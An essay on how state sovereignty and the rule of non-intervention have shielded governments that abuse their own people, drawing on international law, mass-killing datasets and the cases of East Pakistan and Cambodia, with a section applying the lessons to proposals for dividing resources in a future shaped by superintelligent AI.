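# State sovereignty as a shelter for atrocity, and what its record implies for dividing an AI-era future

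## What is state sovereignty, and why compare it with a share of the future?

State sovereignty is supreme authority over a territory, recognized by other states. Almost every inhabited place on Earth has a government that claims sovereignty over it. That government writes the laws, commands the police and decides what the schools teach, and in principle no foreign government may overrule it. The legal rule of non-intervention forbids states to coerce one another over matters that each may decide for itself. The system of legally equal states that follow this rule, or profess to, is called the Westphalian order, after the European peace treaties of 1648.

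Such an order lets people who disagree about God, property or the good life live apart under their own governments, without first settling the disagreement by argument or war. It also leaves them without outside protection from those governments. A rule that bars a state from imposing its religion on a neighbour by force also bars it from forcibly rescuing a minority that the neighbour's government has begun to kill.

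Much the same bargain appears in writing about the far future. If advanced AI opens up the resources of other stars, people with incompatible values might each take a portion and run it as they please. That would spare them a fight over a single plan for everything, and it would leave the inhabitants of each portion under its ruler's control. The history of states is the longest record of such a bargain, but it has to be read carefully because people use "sovereignty" to mean at least four different things.

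### Four meanings of one word

In *Rethinking the sovereign state model*, the American political scientist Stephen Krasner (2001) distinguished four meanings of sovereignty. *International legal sovereignty* is recognition by other states as an independent party that can sign treaties with them. The communist states of eastern Europe had it throughout the Cold War, although the Soviet Union had imposed their regimes. *Westphalian sovereignty* is the exclusion of outside authority from a state's territory. Members of the European Union chose to give up part of it by setting up a common court with authority over them all. *Domestic sovereignty* concerns who holds authority inside a state and how much control they have. Zaire's government had little control in the 1990s, yet other states still recognised Zaire. *Interdependence sovereignty* is control over the movement of goods, money, people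 and disease across the border. Somalia had hardly any in the late 1990s.

Krasner concluded that sovereignty is "a basket of goods that do not necessarily go together". For people whose own government is dangerous, the worst combination is strong domestic sovereignty and strong Westphalian sovereignty, because the ruler is obeyed at home and no outsider has the right to overrule him. The classic theorists, Jean Bodin in France and Thomas Hobbes in England, cared mainly about the domestic kind. Both wrote amid religious wars (rioters almost killed Bodin in Paris in 1572), and both wanted an authority strong enough to end the fighting, with subjects having no right to revolt against it. They worried much more about slaughter in the absence of a ruler than about slaughter by one.

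Krasner also doubts that governments ever followed the Westphalian rule consistently. He calls their conduct "organized hypocrisy" because they profess non-intervention but depart from it when their power or interests give them reason to. Sometimes a government opens itself to scrutiny by signing a human rights accord, whatever other governments do (a convention), or accepts outside conditions in return for something it wants, such as a loan (a contract). Sometimes a stronger state threatens a weaker one that could still refuse (coercion), or dictates terms to one too weak to refuse (imposition). According to Krasner, every major peace settlement from 1648 to the 1995 Dayton agreement on Bosnia broke the rule in some way.

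This complicates any claim that sovereignty sheltered a particular tyrant. If governments break the rule whenever they care enough, a massacre that nobody stopped may have continued more because of indifference than because of the law. Changing the law would help if it had held governments back but would do very little if they were indifferent, and only the details of each case can show which was true.

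### The disputed origins of the rule

The traditional account dates the rule to 1648, when the Peace of Westphalia ended the Thirty Years' War in central Europe. The jurist Leo Gross called the peace "the majestic portal which leads from the old into the new world" (quoted in *Das Westfälische System*, 2008). Many scholars now reject that account. In *Sovereignty, International Relations, and the Westphalian Myth* (2001), Andreas Osiander argued that students of international relations judge the present against a largely imaginary past.

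The terms of the treaties support his view. *The Myth of Westphalia*, a post on the political science blog Duck of Minerva, notes that the negotiators revived the Holy Roman Empire as an authority above the German princes and reduced the princes' control over religion in their own lands. They also made France and Sweden guarantors of the settlement, including its provisions for the Empire's constitution. Giving foreign powers a standing interest in how a country governs itself is close to the opposite of non-intervention. Schmidt's *To Order the Minds of Scholars* (2011) found that the term "Westphalian system" took on its present meaning only from the late 1960s.

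Krasner traces the explicit principle of non-intervention to the eighteenth-century legal theorists Christian Wolff and Emmerich de Vattel, and by 2001 he preferred to call this kind of sovereignty "Vattelian". Wolff held that interfering in another nation's government violates that nation's natural liberty. Vattel, a Swiss jurist whose *The Law of Nations* appeared in 1758, spread the idea among diplomats, although he allowed foreigners to help a people that had risen against an unbearable tyrant. In the nineteenth century, the Latin American republics, which were weak and had stronger states to fear, took up the principle most energetically. The United States did not formally accept it until the 1930s.

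Decolonisation then spread the rule around the world. The United Nations had 51 members at its founding in 1945 and has 193 today. Many of the new members had spent generations under foreign governments that claimed to rule for their benefit, so they had good reason to distrust outsiders who made moral arguments. In 1960 the UN General Assembly, where every state has one vote, declared that a lack of political or economic preparedness should never serve as a pretext for delaying independence. The declaration ended a colonial practice of postponing independence indefinitely. It also meant that a people's claim to independence no longer depended on how well its new rulers would govern.

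The rule in its universal form is therefore younger than many people alive today, and most evidence of how it works at full strength comes from after 1945.

### What the law forbids, and who may make exceptions

Article 2 of the United Nations Charter of 1945 contains the central provisions on state sovereignty. Article 2(1) bases the organisation on the sovereign equality of its members. In Article 2(4), members promise not to threaten or use force against any state's territorial integrity or political independence. Article 2(7) bars the organisation itself from intervening in matters "essentially within the domestic jurisdiction of any state". The Charter also commits members to promoting human rights, but it includes no procedure for enforcing that commitment.

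The Charter allows force in two main cases: self-defence against an armed attack, and action authorised by the Security Council under Chapter VII. The Council, a body of fifteen states, must first determine under Article 39 that there is a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression. It may then order measures short of force under Article 41, such as cutting trade or communications, and if it considers those inadequate, it may authorise military action under Article 42. All UN members have agreed in advance to carry out its decisions. Article 39 does not mention massacre, so the Council can use these powers against a government that is killing its own people only if it chooses to classify the killing as a threat to the peace.

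The veto comes from Article 27(3) of the UN Charter. A Security Council decision on anything other than procedure needs nine votes out of fifteen, including those of all five permanent members: China, France, Russia (which took over the Soviet seat), the United Kingdom and the United States. A proposal with fourteen votes in favour fails if a permanent member casts the fifteenth against it. By long practice, a permanent member's abstention does not block a decision.

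Under the article, a state that is party to a dispute must abstain when the Council is recommending a peaceful settlement under Chapter VI, but not when the Council acts under Chapter VII. A permanent member can therefore veto coercive measures against itself or against a government it wishes to protect. It can also veto the expulsion of a member that persistently violates the Charter, because expulsion requires the Council's recommendation. The Council has no army of its own. In Article 43, members undertook to negotiate agreements that would place forces at its call, but they have never concluded one, so every operation depends on states that volunteer forces.

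The Charter does not explicitly set out a general duty of states to stay out of one another's affairs by means short of force. States set out that duty in later declarations, above all the Friendly Relations Declaration, which the General Assembly adopted in 1970. They agreed that no state should "organize, assist, foment, finance, incite or tolerate" armed activity aimed at the violent overthrow of another's government. The declaration is not a treaty, but the International Court of Justice, the UN's court for disputes between states, relied on it in 1986 in Nicaragua's case against the United States. The United States had armed and trained the contras, rebels who were fighting Nicaragua's left-wing government. The judges treated states' consent to the declaration as evidence that those states regarded its principles as law, and found that non-intervention binds all states as customary law.

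The judges defined a forbidden intervention as one that uses coercion on a matter that a state may decide freely, such as its political, economic, social or cultural system. They rejected moral grounds for an exception, finding no general right to support an opposition in another country because its cause seems worthy, and no right to intervene against an ideology. The United States Congress had also accused Nicaragua of violating human rights. The judges answered that Nicaragua could not violate them with impunity, but that the remedy lay with the monitoring bodies set up by human rights treaties. Force, they wrote, "could not be the appropriate method to monitor or ensure such respect". They quoted their predecessors, who had rejected a right of intervention in a 1949 case because it "would be reserved for the most powerful States".

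How far this reasoning extends is debatable. The case concerned proxy fighters, mined harbours and wrecked oil installations, not a massacre, so it is stronger authority against covert war than against using force to stop a massacre. The judges also accepted that a state may bind itself by agreement on a domestic question, even on holding free elections. Conditions on self-rule are therefore lawful if the state consents to them, but the judges thought that breaking such an agreement would not justify force.

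### The four atrocity crimes

The same judges wrote that a state's domestic policy is its own business, "provided of course that it does not violate any obligation of international law". The most serious of those obligations concern four kinds of conduct that diplomats call atrocity crimes.

Genocide has the narrowest definition. The 1948 Genocide Convention defines it as any of five acts committed with intent to destroy a national, ethnic, racial or religious group in whole or in part. The acts are killing members of the group, causing them serious bodily or mental harm, imposing conditions of life calculated to destroy the group physically, preventing births within it, and forcibly transferring its children to another group. Intent is hard to prove. The definition also omits political groups and social classes, so a ruler who kills a million supposed class enemies may not be guilty of genocide.

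Crimes against humanity cover much of that gap. They include murder, extermination, enslavement, torture and similar acts when committed as part of a widespread or systematic attack on civilians, in peace or in war. War crimes are serious violations of the laws of armed conflict, such as killing prisoners. Ethnic cleansing means using force or intimidation to drive a group out of an area. No treaty defines it, and prosecutors charge it under the other categories. Governments named all four together in 2005, when they adopted the Responsibility to Protect, a political commitment.

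States that join the Genocide Convention undertake to prevent genocide as well as punish it, but the treaty gives them no new means of doing so. Any party may call on the organs of the United Nations to act, but coercive measures require the approval of the Security Council, where any permanent member can veto them. In 2007, in Bosnia's case against Serbia, the International Court of Justice held that states must use the means reasonably available to them to prevent genocide, within the limits of international law. On the majority reading, then, international law forbids a government to exterminate part of its population and also forbids other states to stop it by force unless the Council approves. Defenders of humanitarian intervention, the use of force in another state without its consent to stop grave abuse of people there, dispute the second prohibition.

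### A share, and the beings who live on it

Plans for dividing the future usually start from superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans at nearly all intellectual work. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn treated it as a speculative prospect in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (2020). Others have since given dates for it. In *AI 2040*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project offers as a recommendation, the American and Chinese governments act to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Superintelligent machines might design and build probes that travel to other stars, construct industry there and send out more probes. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) lists space governance and digital minds among the "grand challenges" that an intelligence explosion would bring.

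Digital minds are minds that run on computers, including copies of human minds. Nobody yet knows whether they could suffer. If they can, the number at risk might far exceed any human population, because a ruler with enough energy and hardware could make more of them at will. That ruler might also choose their characters. *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, raises the possibility that people could design digital minds to enjoy their servitude and never complain about it, even though it might still be bad.

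A share is a portion of future resources, such as a star system or a galaxy, that its holder controls. In an example from the same Forethought essay, most people want a future that ordinary moral opinion would call good, while a small group of utilitarians wants the largest possible sum of wellbeing. The majority could take the Milky Way and the minority all the other galaxies within reach, and each side would get nearly everything it hoped for. Separate spheres also have appeal on Earth. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* suggests that the United States look for credible ways to promise that it will respect other nations' sovereignty once AI matches human abilities in general, so that those nations feel less need to race to build it.

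If no law stands above its holder, a share of the future is authority over both resources and the beings who live on them. *Contra the AI 2040 Epilogue on permanent inequality*, a critical essay, describes that scenario's shares as permanent property rights over cosmic resources, which owners may sell, and objects mainly that some people would end up with far more than others. On Earth, a landowner holds land under a state's law, which also protects the people who live and work there. Without that law, owning a place means governing everyone in it. Plans differ over how much law, if any, would remain above the holder of a share.

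In the extreme case, the holder of a share of the future would have every kind of sovereignty that Krasner distinguishes. Other holders would recognise the title to the share, and no outside authority would operate within it. Superintelligent machines would carry out the holder's orders there. The holder would also control everything that crossed the boundary, including any inhabitant who wanted to leave. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) draws a parallel with the anarchy among nation states. It warns that if space favours defence, so that holding a star system is much easier than taking one, each system can govern itself in peace, but the rest of the universe may be powerless to stop a cruel one from creating suffering on an astronomical scale.

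Some rulers whom outsiders recognised and left alone killed or enslaved the people under them. The claim to test is that this is evidence that some holders of a share of the future would do the same unless something prevented it. The comparison could understate or overstate the risk. Rulers on Earth have needed soldiers, workers and taxpayers, who could desert, strike or flee, whereas the holder of a galaxy might need nobody and might design its own subjects. But great abundance could remove many of the motives behind past atrocities, and superintelligence might let people inspect a share and enforce promises about how its inhabitants live more reliably than any treaty body has managed with a state.

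## How does sovereignty help rulers who abuse their own people?

A ruler can kill people without sovereignty by using soldiers, police and obedient officials, all of whom a warlord may command even if no foreign government recognises him. Sovereignty adds protection from outsiders and access to things they give mainly to governments, such as loans and troops sent on request. A ruler gains these advantages in separate ways, so a reform that blocked one could leave the others in place.

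### Force, courts and borders

The legal ban on force makes it riskier for other governments to rescue a ruler's victims. A government that sends soldiers to stop a massacre next door without the Security Council's approval risks being condemned as an aggressor, and the ruler it attacks may lawfully ask others for help. African governments wrote similar principles into the charter of the Organization of African Unity (OAU), which they founded in 1963. In *Why Africa's Weak States Persist*, the political scientists Jackson and Rosberg (1982) argued that these principles appealed to African governments because they shared a weakness. Most had internal enemies whom a neighbour could arm, so they all gained from a rule against doing so. Jackson and Rosberg also counted the 1978–79 war between Uganda and Tanzania among the OAU's few significant failures, although it ended what they called Idi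 Amin's tyranny.

The ban on foreign force is also lopsided, because it forbids force against a government but generally permits force at a government's invitation. A ruler fighting a rebellion can call in a foreign army, but the people he is attacking usually have no right to do the same. Jackson and Rosberg noted that French troops strengthened the governments of several French-speaking African countries, and that Cuban soldiers and Soviet arms decided whether the regimes in Angola and Ethiopia survived.

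Immunity also protects rulers personally, because foreign courts may not try a serving head of state, head of government or foreign minister, whatever the charge. The International Court of Justice applied this rule in 2002, after a Belgian judge issued an arrest warrant for the Congolese foreign minister over speeches that allegedly incited the killing of Tutsis. The court found that the warrant violated his immunity and that customary law made no exception for war crimes or crimes against humanity. It added that his own country could still try him or waive his immunity, and that an international court with jurisdiction could try him even while he held office. But a dictator usually controls both the courts at home and the government that would have to waive his immunity, and an international court relies on others to arrest him.

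Much of the protection sovereignty gives a ruler ends when he loses power. In 1999, nine years after Augusto Pinochet gave up Chile's presidency, British judges ruled that the former dictator could face extradition for torture. Rulers who have committed such crimes therefore have another reason to stay in power.

Control of the border lets a government decide who sees what it is doing. It can refuse visas to journalists and investigators, and the UN General Assembly's 1991 principles for emergency aid call for the affected country's consent. Human rights law gives people the right to leave any country but no general right to enter another, so other states' border controls can trap people even when an abusive government wants them to leave.

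Secrecy also distorts the evidence. The Uppsala Conflict Data Program, a Swedish research project that counts deaths in organised violence, draws on newswires, translations of local news, reports by aid and human rights groups, and social media, according to the *UCDP One-sided Violence Codebook* (Pettersson, 2026). The count is likely to be too low in countries where the government has silenced or expelled most of those sources, so the error is not random.

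### What recognition is worth

Jackson and Rosberg set out to explain why none of the forty-odd states of sub-Saharan Africa had broken up or lost territory to a neighbour by force. This was puzzling because central governments in Angola, Chad, Ethiopia, Nigeria, Sudan, Uganda and Zaire had all lost control of important parts of their territory at some time since independence. By the sociologist Max Weber's test, which requires a state to hold a monopoly of force, several of these countries had periodically ceased to be states.

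Jackson and Rosberg distinguished empirical statehood, or working control at home, from juridical statehood, or recognition abroad, much as Krasner later separated domestic from international legal sovereignty. Many African states had little empirical statehood, and Jackson and Rosberg argued that juridical statehood kept them in existence. They compared Transkei with Lesotho. Transkei, a "homeland" that South Africa's apartheid government had set up for black people, was as much of a working state as some African countries, but only South Africa recognised it. Lesotho, which South Africa surrounds, had the same rights as any other state because Britain had granted it independence and the rest of the world had accepted this.

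European rulers generally had to win and hold territory before others recognized it as theirs, but in Africa recognition came first, and it shut out anyone who wanted a different border. When the OAU debated Somali claims to part of Kenya, the Kenyan delegation answered that Somalis who disliked living in Kenya were free to leave but could not take the land with them. Eritrea and South Sudan have since become independent after long wars, but in both cases the government they were leaving eventually agreed.

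Legal status protected states much better than it protected individual rulers. Jackson and Rosberg counted more than 41 successful coups in 22 countries between 1958 and the summer of 1981. Each new ruler took over a country whose borders and UN membership were as secure as before. International society, they wrote, does not "protect individuals or private groups from their governments". Their evidence explains why weak states survive. It also supports the charge that aid and recognition kept some corrupt and incompetent governments going, and that donors could not control how those governments spent the money, but not the broader charge that sovereignty sheltered murder.

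The philosopher Thomas Pogge argues that seizing the capital gives a new ruler legal powers that a thief lacks. Someone who buys goods stolen from a warehouse does not own them, but when a group overthrows an elected government and sells the country's oil, the buyer becomes the legal owner, and courts and police around the world will defend the purchase. Pogge (2007), in *Freedom from Poverty as a Human Right*, calls this power to pass on valid title the international resource privilege. The borrowing privilege lets whoever holds power take loans in the country's name, which later governments must repay. Pogge (2006), in *Global Institutions and the Role of Resources*, adds two more privileges, concerning treaties and arms.

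These privileges help a ruler without popular support, because he can pay soldiers and buy weapons with money he does not have to raise from taxpayers. They also make a coup more attractive. If the government installed by the coup falls, the next one inherits its debt.

Zaire under Mobutu Sese Seko, who took power in a coup in 1965, shows how these advantages combine. Recognition entitled his government to sell the copper of Shaba province and to borrow abroad. Jackson and Rosberg reported an estimate that the governing elite misappropriated as much as 60 percent of the national budget each year. Rebels based in Angola invaded Shaba in 1977 and again in 1978. Mobutu's army could not stop them, but his government kept its legal right to the province's copper. He appealed to Morocco, Belgium, France and the United States, which saved his regime. When he fell in 1997, the country still owed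 the debts. Recognition alone does not explain his long rule, because Cold War rivalry gave Western governments their own reasons to rescue him, but it allowed them to do so lawfully.

Another philosopher, Leif Wenar, has developed Pogge's point into an argument about property. The two main UN human rights covenants declare that peoples may freely dispose of their natural wealth. Wenar infers that a country's resources belong to its people, and that a government may sell them only as the people's agent. A government acts as their agent only if citizens can find out about the sales and object without fear. Where they cannot, Wenar argues, foreign companies that buy from the regime are handling stolen goods.

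Pogge and Wenar both want democracies to boycott such regimes, and expect boycotts to encourage reform. Nili, in *Conceptualizing the curse*, supports the boycott but rejects that reason for it. He argues that liberal democracies should stop trading with severe oppressors because of what the democracies themselves become through the trade. If other customers buy the oil instead, a boycott might do little for the people under the regime, which would weaken the argument based on reform but not Nili's.

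A less demanding remedy would be for a new democracy at risk of a coup to amend its constitution, denying any future unconstitutional government the authority to borrow in the country's name or sell public property. Banks and oil companies would then have to worry about whether a later government or a court would honour their contracts, which would make a coup less profitable. But the amendment would have little effect if foreign courts still treated whoever held the capital city as the lawful seller.

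### How much killing governments do

The largest and best-known total comes from the American political scientist R. J. Rummel, who popularised the word "democide". Rummel's *Democide in Totalitarian States* defines it as the murder of any person or people by a government. His web page *20th Century Democide* gives 262 million victims between 1900 and 1999. His earlier total was 174 million, and two revisions account for the whole increase. He had counted none of the deaths in China's famine of 1958–62 as murder, but later counted 38 million. He also added 50 million deaths under colonial rule to an earlier figure of 870,000. Rummel (2005) said that his study of King Leopold's rule in the Congo had prompted the colonial revision.

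A third of the final total therefore depends on whether a famine counts as murder and on a late revision to the figures for a whole category of regimes. Specialists have also disputed the underlying numbers. In *Tito's Slaughterhouse*, Dulić (2004) checked Rummel's estimates for communist Yugoslavia against demographic research and found them unreliable because they came largely from hearsay and highly biased authors. Governments certainly killed tens of millions of people in the twentieth century, but the figure of 262 million is too uncertain to support an argument that depends on its size.

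Barbara Harff, who had reviewed Rummel's work critically, used a narrower definition than his. In *No Lessons Learned from the Holocaust?*, Harff (2003) counted genocides and "politicides", in which the killers select victims mainly for their political opposition. She required a sustained policy, by a government or by a contending authority in a civil war, that aimed to destroy a group in whole or in part. By this standard, nearly 50 episodes had killed between 12 and 22 million people since the Second World War.

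Harff studied 126 civil wars and regime collapses that began between 1955 and 1997 to find out why some led to genocide or politicide when most did not. She compared conditions in the 35 that did, one year before the killing started, with conditions in the other 91. Six conditions helped to distinguish the two groups. In the table, an odds ratio of 2 means that the odds of mass killing were twice as high where the condition held.

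| Condition | Odds ratio |
|---|---|
| Autocracy, rather than full or partial democracy | 3.50 |
| An earlier genocide or politicide since 1955 | 3.39 |
| Low openness to trade | 2.58 |
| A ruling elite drawn from an ethnic minority | 2.56 |
| A ruling ideology that justifies persecuting some category of people | 2.55 |
| More political upheaval over the previous 15 years | 1.70 |

The model puts the probability at about 3 percent for a country in crisis with none of the six and 90 percent for one with all six, although the confidence interval for the latter runs from 66 to 98 percent.

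The model correctly classified 26 of the 35 killing episodes (74 percent) and 66 of the 91 other cases. It raised 51 alarms, 25 of them false. These results came from the same cases Harff had used to build the model, which are easier to classify than new ones. Hazlett (2011), in *New Lessons Learned?*, tested it on a decade of later data and found that it gave no usable forecast without adjustment. Later models have done better, and Goldsmith and Butcher (2017) judged a set of published forecasts reasonably accurate, though far from perfect.

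A newer dataset shows how much the count of mass killings depends on the definition. *Introducing the Targeted Mass Killing Dataset* (Butcher, Goldsmith and colleagues, 2020) sets the threshold at 25 deaths in a year and includes campaigns meant to terrify a group into believing that its survival was at risk. Butcher and colleagues found 201 episodes between 1946 and 2017, 85 of which met their own threshold for genocide or politicide. They also disagreed with some of Harff's largest entries. Harff counted all of Sudan's first civil war as a politicide with at least 400,000 victims, but they found evidence of targeted mass killing only in two massacres in 1965. They left out Angola's civil war, to which Harff attributed 500,000 victims, because they found that most civilians there had died of disease and hunger and that both armies killed their own supporters as readily as the other side's.

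Their results support Harff on the importance of conflict. Civil wars, wars between states and successful coups were associated with a higher risk of targeted mass killing, and wealth with a lower risk. The article's text reports no significant link between regime type and killing by governments, but its regression table shows a significantly lower risk in electoral democracies than in closed autocracies. Non-state armed groups were more likely to begin such killing in regimes between closed autocracy and liberal democracy.

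Those groups dominate the most recent figures. Uppsala University's researchers define one-sided violence as the use of armed force against civilians, by a government or an organised group, that causes at least 25 deaths in a year. Their *UCDP* (2026) recorded about 76,500 such deaths in 2025, the most since the Rwandan genocide of 1994. Rustad (2026), in *Conflict trends*, a review of the same data for the Peace Research Institute Oslo, gives 14,200 for 2024. Killings in and around El Fasher, a Sudanese city that a paramilitary alliance had captured, account for most of the increase. Rustad attributes almost 5,900 of the 2025 deaths, or about 8 percent, to governments, and singles out the violence after Tanzania's election.

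These figures don't show that governments have become a minor danger to civilians. One extraordinary massacre dominates the year's total, and the definition favours governments because, as Pettersson explains, it excludes extrajudicial killings in custody, meaning those a state carries out in its prisons or other official buildings. The figures also leave out civilians who die in battles between armies. Counts of the same violence can differ enormously. ACLED, an organisation that maps violent events, recorded just over 4,200 civilian deaths during the first eleven months of 2025 in attacks by the Rapid Support Forces, the main force in the alliance that took El Fasher. It warned that the true number was probably much higher.

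### Does sovereignty cause the killing?

The recent figures weaken the simplest version of the charge that sovereignty shelters atrocity. The forces that took El Fasher were fighting Sudan's recognised government, which could lawfully have invited foreign troops to stop them, so sovereignty gave the killers no legal protection of their own. The massacre was closer to the disorder Hobbes feared than to a ruler's abuse of his own people.

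Harff found a similar pattern among governments. All but one of the 37 episodes on her list since 1955 happened during or just after a political upheaval. Most of the rulers responsible were struggling to win or keep power, not ruling securely behind their borders.

However, her list starts after Stalin's death and omits China's famine, which happened under a government in firm control. The Chinese case is awkward for both sides of the argument. It shows that a secure ruler can cause death on a scale that few civil wars approach, but Mao's government had only part of the recognition that supposedly shelters such rulers. The United States did not recognise it, and the rival government in Taiwan held China's seat at the United Nations until 1971. A huge army and closed borders protected Mao at least as well as any legal rule did.

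Conquest and empire are a larger problem for the claim. Many of the worst killings before 1945 were of people who had no recognised state or had just lost one. Most of the Jews whom Nazi Germany murdered lived in countries it had invaded. Butcher and colleagues mention indigenous peoples in Brazil, Russia and elsewhere whom imperial or settler societies wiped out, and suggest that such total destruction was more common in the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries than after 1945. Rummel's estimate of 50 million colonial deaths may be badly wrong, but foreign rule was still often lethal.

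The modern datasets largely miss this history because they start so late, and some also leave out colonies in the years they do cover. Harff excluded killings in Angola in 1961–62 because Angola still belonged to Portugal. A study that starts when most of the world is becoming independent and leaves out the remaining colonies will find that sovereign governments do most of the killing.

Sovereignty is partly to blame for the abuses of empire. A colonial power could treat what it did in a colony as its own affair, which kept rivals out, while the colonised had no sovereignty to invoke. But the European governments of the time also made sovereignty conditional. As Jackson and Rosberg recount, these governments admitted other peoples to the society of states only if those peoples met a standard of civilisation that Europeans had set, and they treated nearly all of Africa as having failed it.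 Anyone who wants to attach conditions to self-rule today has to explain who will judge whether they are met, and why that judge would not use the role to conquer others.

The rule that protects a bad government from invasion also protects its people and those living under better governments nearby. Invasions kill soldiers and civilians, and occupiers often have less reason than a native ruler to keep the inhabitants alive. After 1945, governments came to treat conquest as illegitimate, and African states kept their borders almost unchanged, though many were too weak to defend them. Some of that peace must have had other causes, such as nuclear weapons and the declining value of land. But if the norm against conquest caused even a modest share of it, the norm has probably saved many lives.

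Uppsala University attributes at least 94,700 deaths in 2025 to the war between Russia and Ukraine, which began when Russia violated Ukraine's borders. That is about sixteen times as many people as all the world's governments killed in recorded one-sided violence that year. The comparison is rough because most of the dead in Ukraine were probably soldiers, and because the figure for one-sided violence omits killings in custody. The number of conflicts between states also rose from two in 2023 to eight in 2025, the most since records began in 1946, so whatever protection the norm has given may be weakening.

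None of these datasets can isolate the effect of sovereignty. Since decolonisation, almost every government able to kill on a large scale has also been internationally recognised, so there is no good comparison group of equally powerful rulers without recognition. Rebels are a poor substitute because they usually kill during a war. The data also omit massacres that rulers decided against because they feared foreign troops, and invasions that never happened because the attacker expected condemnation.

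Harff came closest to measuring the effect of outside pressure. She expected leaders of isolated countries to believe they could destroy a group without facing consequences from abroad, and her result for trade fits that expectation. But her measure of political ties, membership of international organisations, made no significant difference. She also regarded openness to trade as a sign that a country's elite respected the rule of law. If so, the restraint may have come from within the country.

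Her account of the killings in Uganda, Rwanda and Burundi in the 1970s and 1980s suggests that indifference, more than law, explains some failures to act. The countries were poor, the major powers saw no threat to their own security there, and there was very little international concern.

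## What did other states do about atrocities before 2001?

We have good records of what outsiders knew about the atrocities in East Pakistan, Cambodia, Uganda, Rwanda and Kosovo, and of how they explained their responses. These five cases therefore help to show whether law or indifference held governments back. They cannot show how often outsiders step in or how often they succeed, because historians and lawyers often study them for a famous invasion or a famous failure to send troops. A fair sample would also include massacres that few people abroad ever heard of.

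### East Pakistan, 1971

Pakistan once had two halves, with India between them. In December 1970 the Awami League, a party from the Bengali-speaking east, won a majority in the national parliament, but the army, whose soldiers came mostly from the west, would not let it govern. On 25 March 1971 troops attacked Dacca, the eastern capital. Silverman's *President's Views*, drawing on Gary Bass's history, describes soldiers rounding up Hindus in the villages and shooting them, and puts the Bengali dead at about 300,000. Bangladesh's government has long given a figure of three million, while a Pakistani commission of inquiry admitted to only about 26,000. According to ADST's *Our government has evidenced moral bankruptcy* (2014), from an archive of American diplomats' recollections, 10 million people fled the country and another 30 million had to leave their homes.

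The American government knew of the killing within days. On 28 March Henry Kissinger, the national security adviser, told President Nixon that the consul in Dacca wanted a statement condemning it, "But of course we won't consider it", according to a transcript that IANS (2026) reported. On 6 April twenty American officials in East Pakistan sent a formal protest, *Telegram From the Consulate General in Dacca to the Department of State*. They wrote that the word genocide applied, and that their government had declined to intervene, "even morally", because it regarded the conflict as a "purely internal matter of a sovereign state". The consul general, Archer Blood, endorsed the protest without signing it and predicted that the Bengalis would win. The State Department replied that reports of atrocities conflicted.

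Condemning a massacre does not coerce anyone, so sovereignty was a poor excuse for silence. Nixon had a stronger reason to stay silent, because Pakistan's president was carrying messages between Washington and Beijing, and Kissinger set out from Pakistan that July on his secret trip to China. Declassified documents edited by Sajit Gandhi (2002) trace the resulting policy of favouring Pakistan, which Americans came to call "the Tilt". The National Security Archive's summary of one document gives the Pakistani explanation that the army "had to kill people in order to keep country together".

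India took in the refugees, trained Bengali guerrillas and prepared for war. When Pakistan bombed Indian airfields on 3 December, India invaded openly, and the Pakistani forces in the east surrendered thirteen days later. India's ambassador told the Security Council that his country had the purest of motives and wanted to rescue the people of East Bengal. But India justified the invasion mainly as self-defence, both against Pakistan's attack and against the influx of refugees, which it described as a kind of aggression. India also had an obvious strategic interest in the war, which split its chief enemy in two.

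Most governments did not accept India's case. After the Soviet Union, India's ally, vetoed Security Council resolutions calling for a ceasefire, the General Assembly voted 104 to 11 for a ceasefire and the withdrawal of troops. The United States sent an aircraft carrier to the Bay of Bengal. Yet nobody tried to undo the result. Indian troops left within a few months, and Pakistan recognised Bangladesh in 1974. Bangladesh joined the United Nations the same year, two years after China vetoed its first application.

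### Cambodia, 1975 to 1979

The Khmer Rouge, a communist movement under Pol Pot, captured Phnom Penh in April 1975. They emptied the cities, forced the population to work in the countryside, and executed former officials, educated people, members of ethnic minorities and eventually many of their own cadres. Historians commonly estimate that 1.5 to 2 million of Cambodia's about 8 million people died from execution, hunger, overwork and disease. The Soviet Union's delegate at the UN spoke of 3 million, but he was defending the invasion that had overthrown the regime.

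Cambodian refugees told people abroad about the atrocities early on. France's foreign minister condemned the Khmer Rouge regime at the UN in 1976, and Austria co-sponsored a proposal for an investigation by the Commission on Human Rights in 1978. No government used force to stop the killing until Vietnam did, after a long border war in which Khmer Rouge troops raided Vietnamese villages. Keesing's Record of World Events (1979), a digest of contemporary reports, describes an invasion on 25 December 1978 by about 100,000 Vietnamese soldiers and about 20,000 Cambodian opponents of the regime. They took Phnom Penh on 7 January 1979.

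Vietnam did not claim a right to rescue Cambodians. Its foreign minister had said in mid-December that its troops were only defending their own country. After the invasion began, the foreign ministry called reports of it an "odious slander" and said the fighting was a Cambodian uprising, an internal affair in which nobody had the right to interfere. With Vietnam's army in the Cambodian capital, the government Vietnam had installed also appealed to the rule of non-intervention, arguing that the Security Council would be intervening in Cambodia's affairs if it gave the Khmer Rouge a hearing.

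The United States said it took great exception to Cambodia's human rights record but objected on principle to another state's unilateral intervention. Thirteen of the Security Council's fifteen members supported a call for foreign forces to leave, but the Soviet Union vetoed it. China, the Khmer Rouge's main backer, briefly invaded northern Vietnam in February. Later that year, the General Assembly demanded the immediate withdrawal of all foreign forces from Cambodia, as United Nations University's *Kampuchea (1978–1981)* (2024) recounts.

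The Assembly also had to decide who would occupy Cambodia's seat. The Khmer Rouge had lost the capital and most of the country, but on 21 September 1979 the Assembly accepted their delegation by 71 votes to 35, with 34 abstentions. In the debate, recorded in UN General Assembly's *4th Plenary Meeting* (1979), West Germany's delegate condemned Pol Pot's crimes but argued that rejecting his delegation would reward an armed intervention. Italy's delegate said he would have voted in line with his government's condemnation of the regime if the principles of the Charter had not been at stake. Greece called the decision the lesser of two evils. France abstained because it would accept neither a regime accused of genocide nor one that had come to power through military aggression.

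India and six other countries proposed leaving Cambodia's UN seat empty, which would have denied recognition to the Khmer Rouge without giving it to Vietnam's client government. The General Assembly voted 76 to 39 against considering this proposal first, and never voted on the proposal itself. The choice concerned only recognition, and leaving the seat empty would not have required anyone to use force.

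The votes for the Khmer Rouge delegation are the clearest evidence in the five cases that governments gave the rule against invasion more weight than a ruler's crimes. But their motive is hard to isolate from Cold War loyalties, because many of the governments that supported the delegation opposed the Soviet Union, Vietnam's ally. The Soviet delegate pointed out that some of them had rejected a rival Cambodian government in 1973 because it did not control Phnom Penh.

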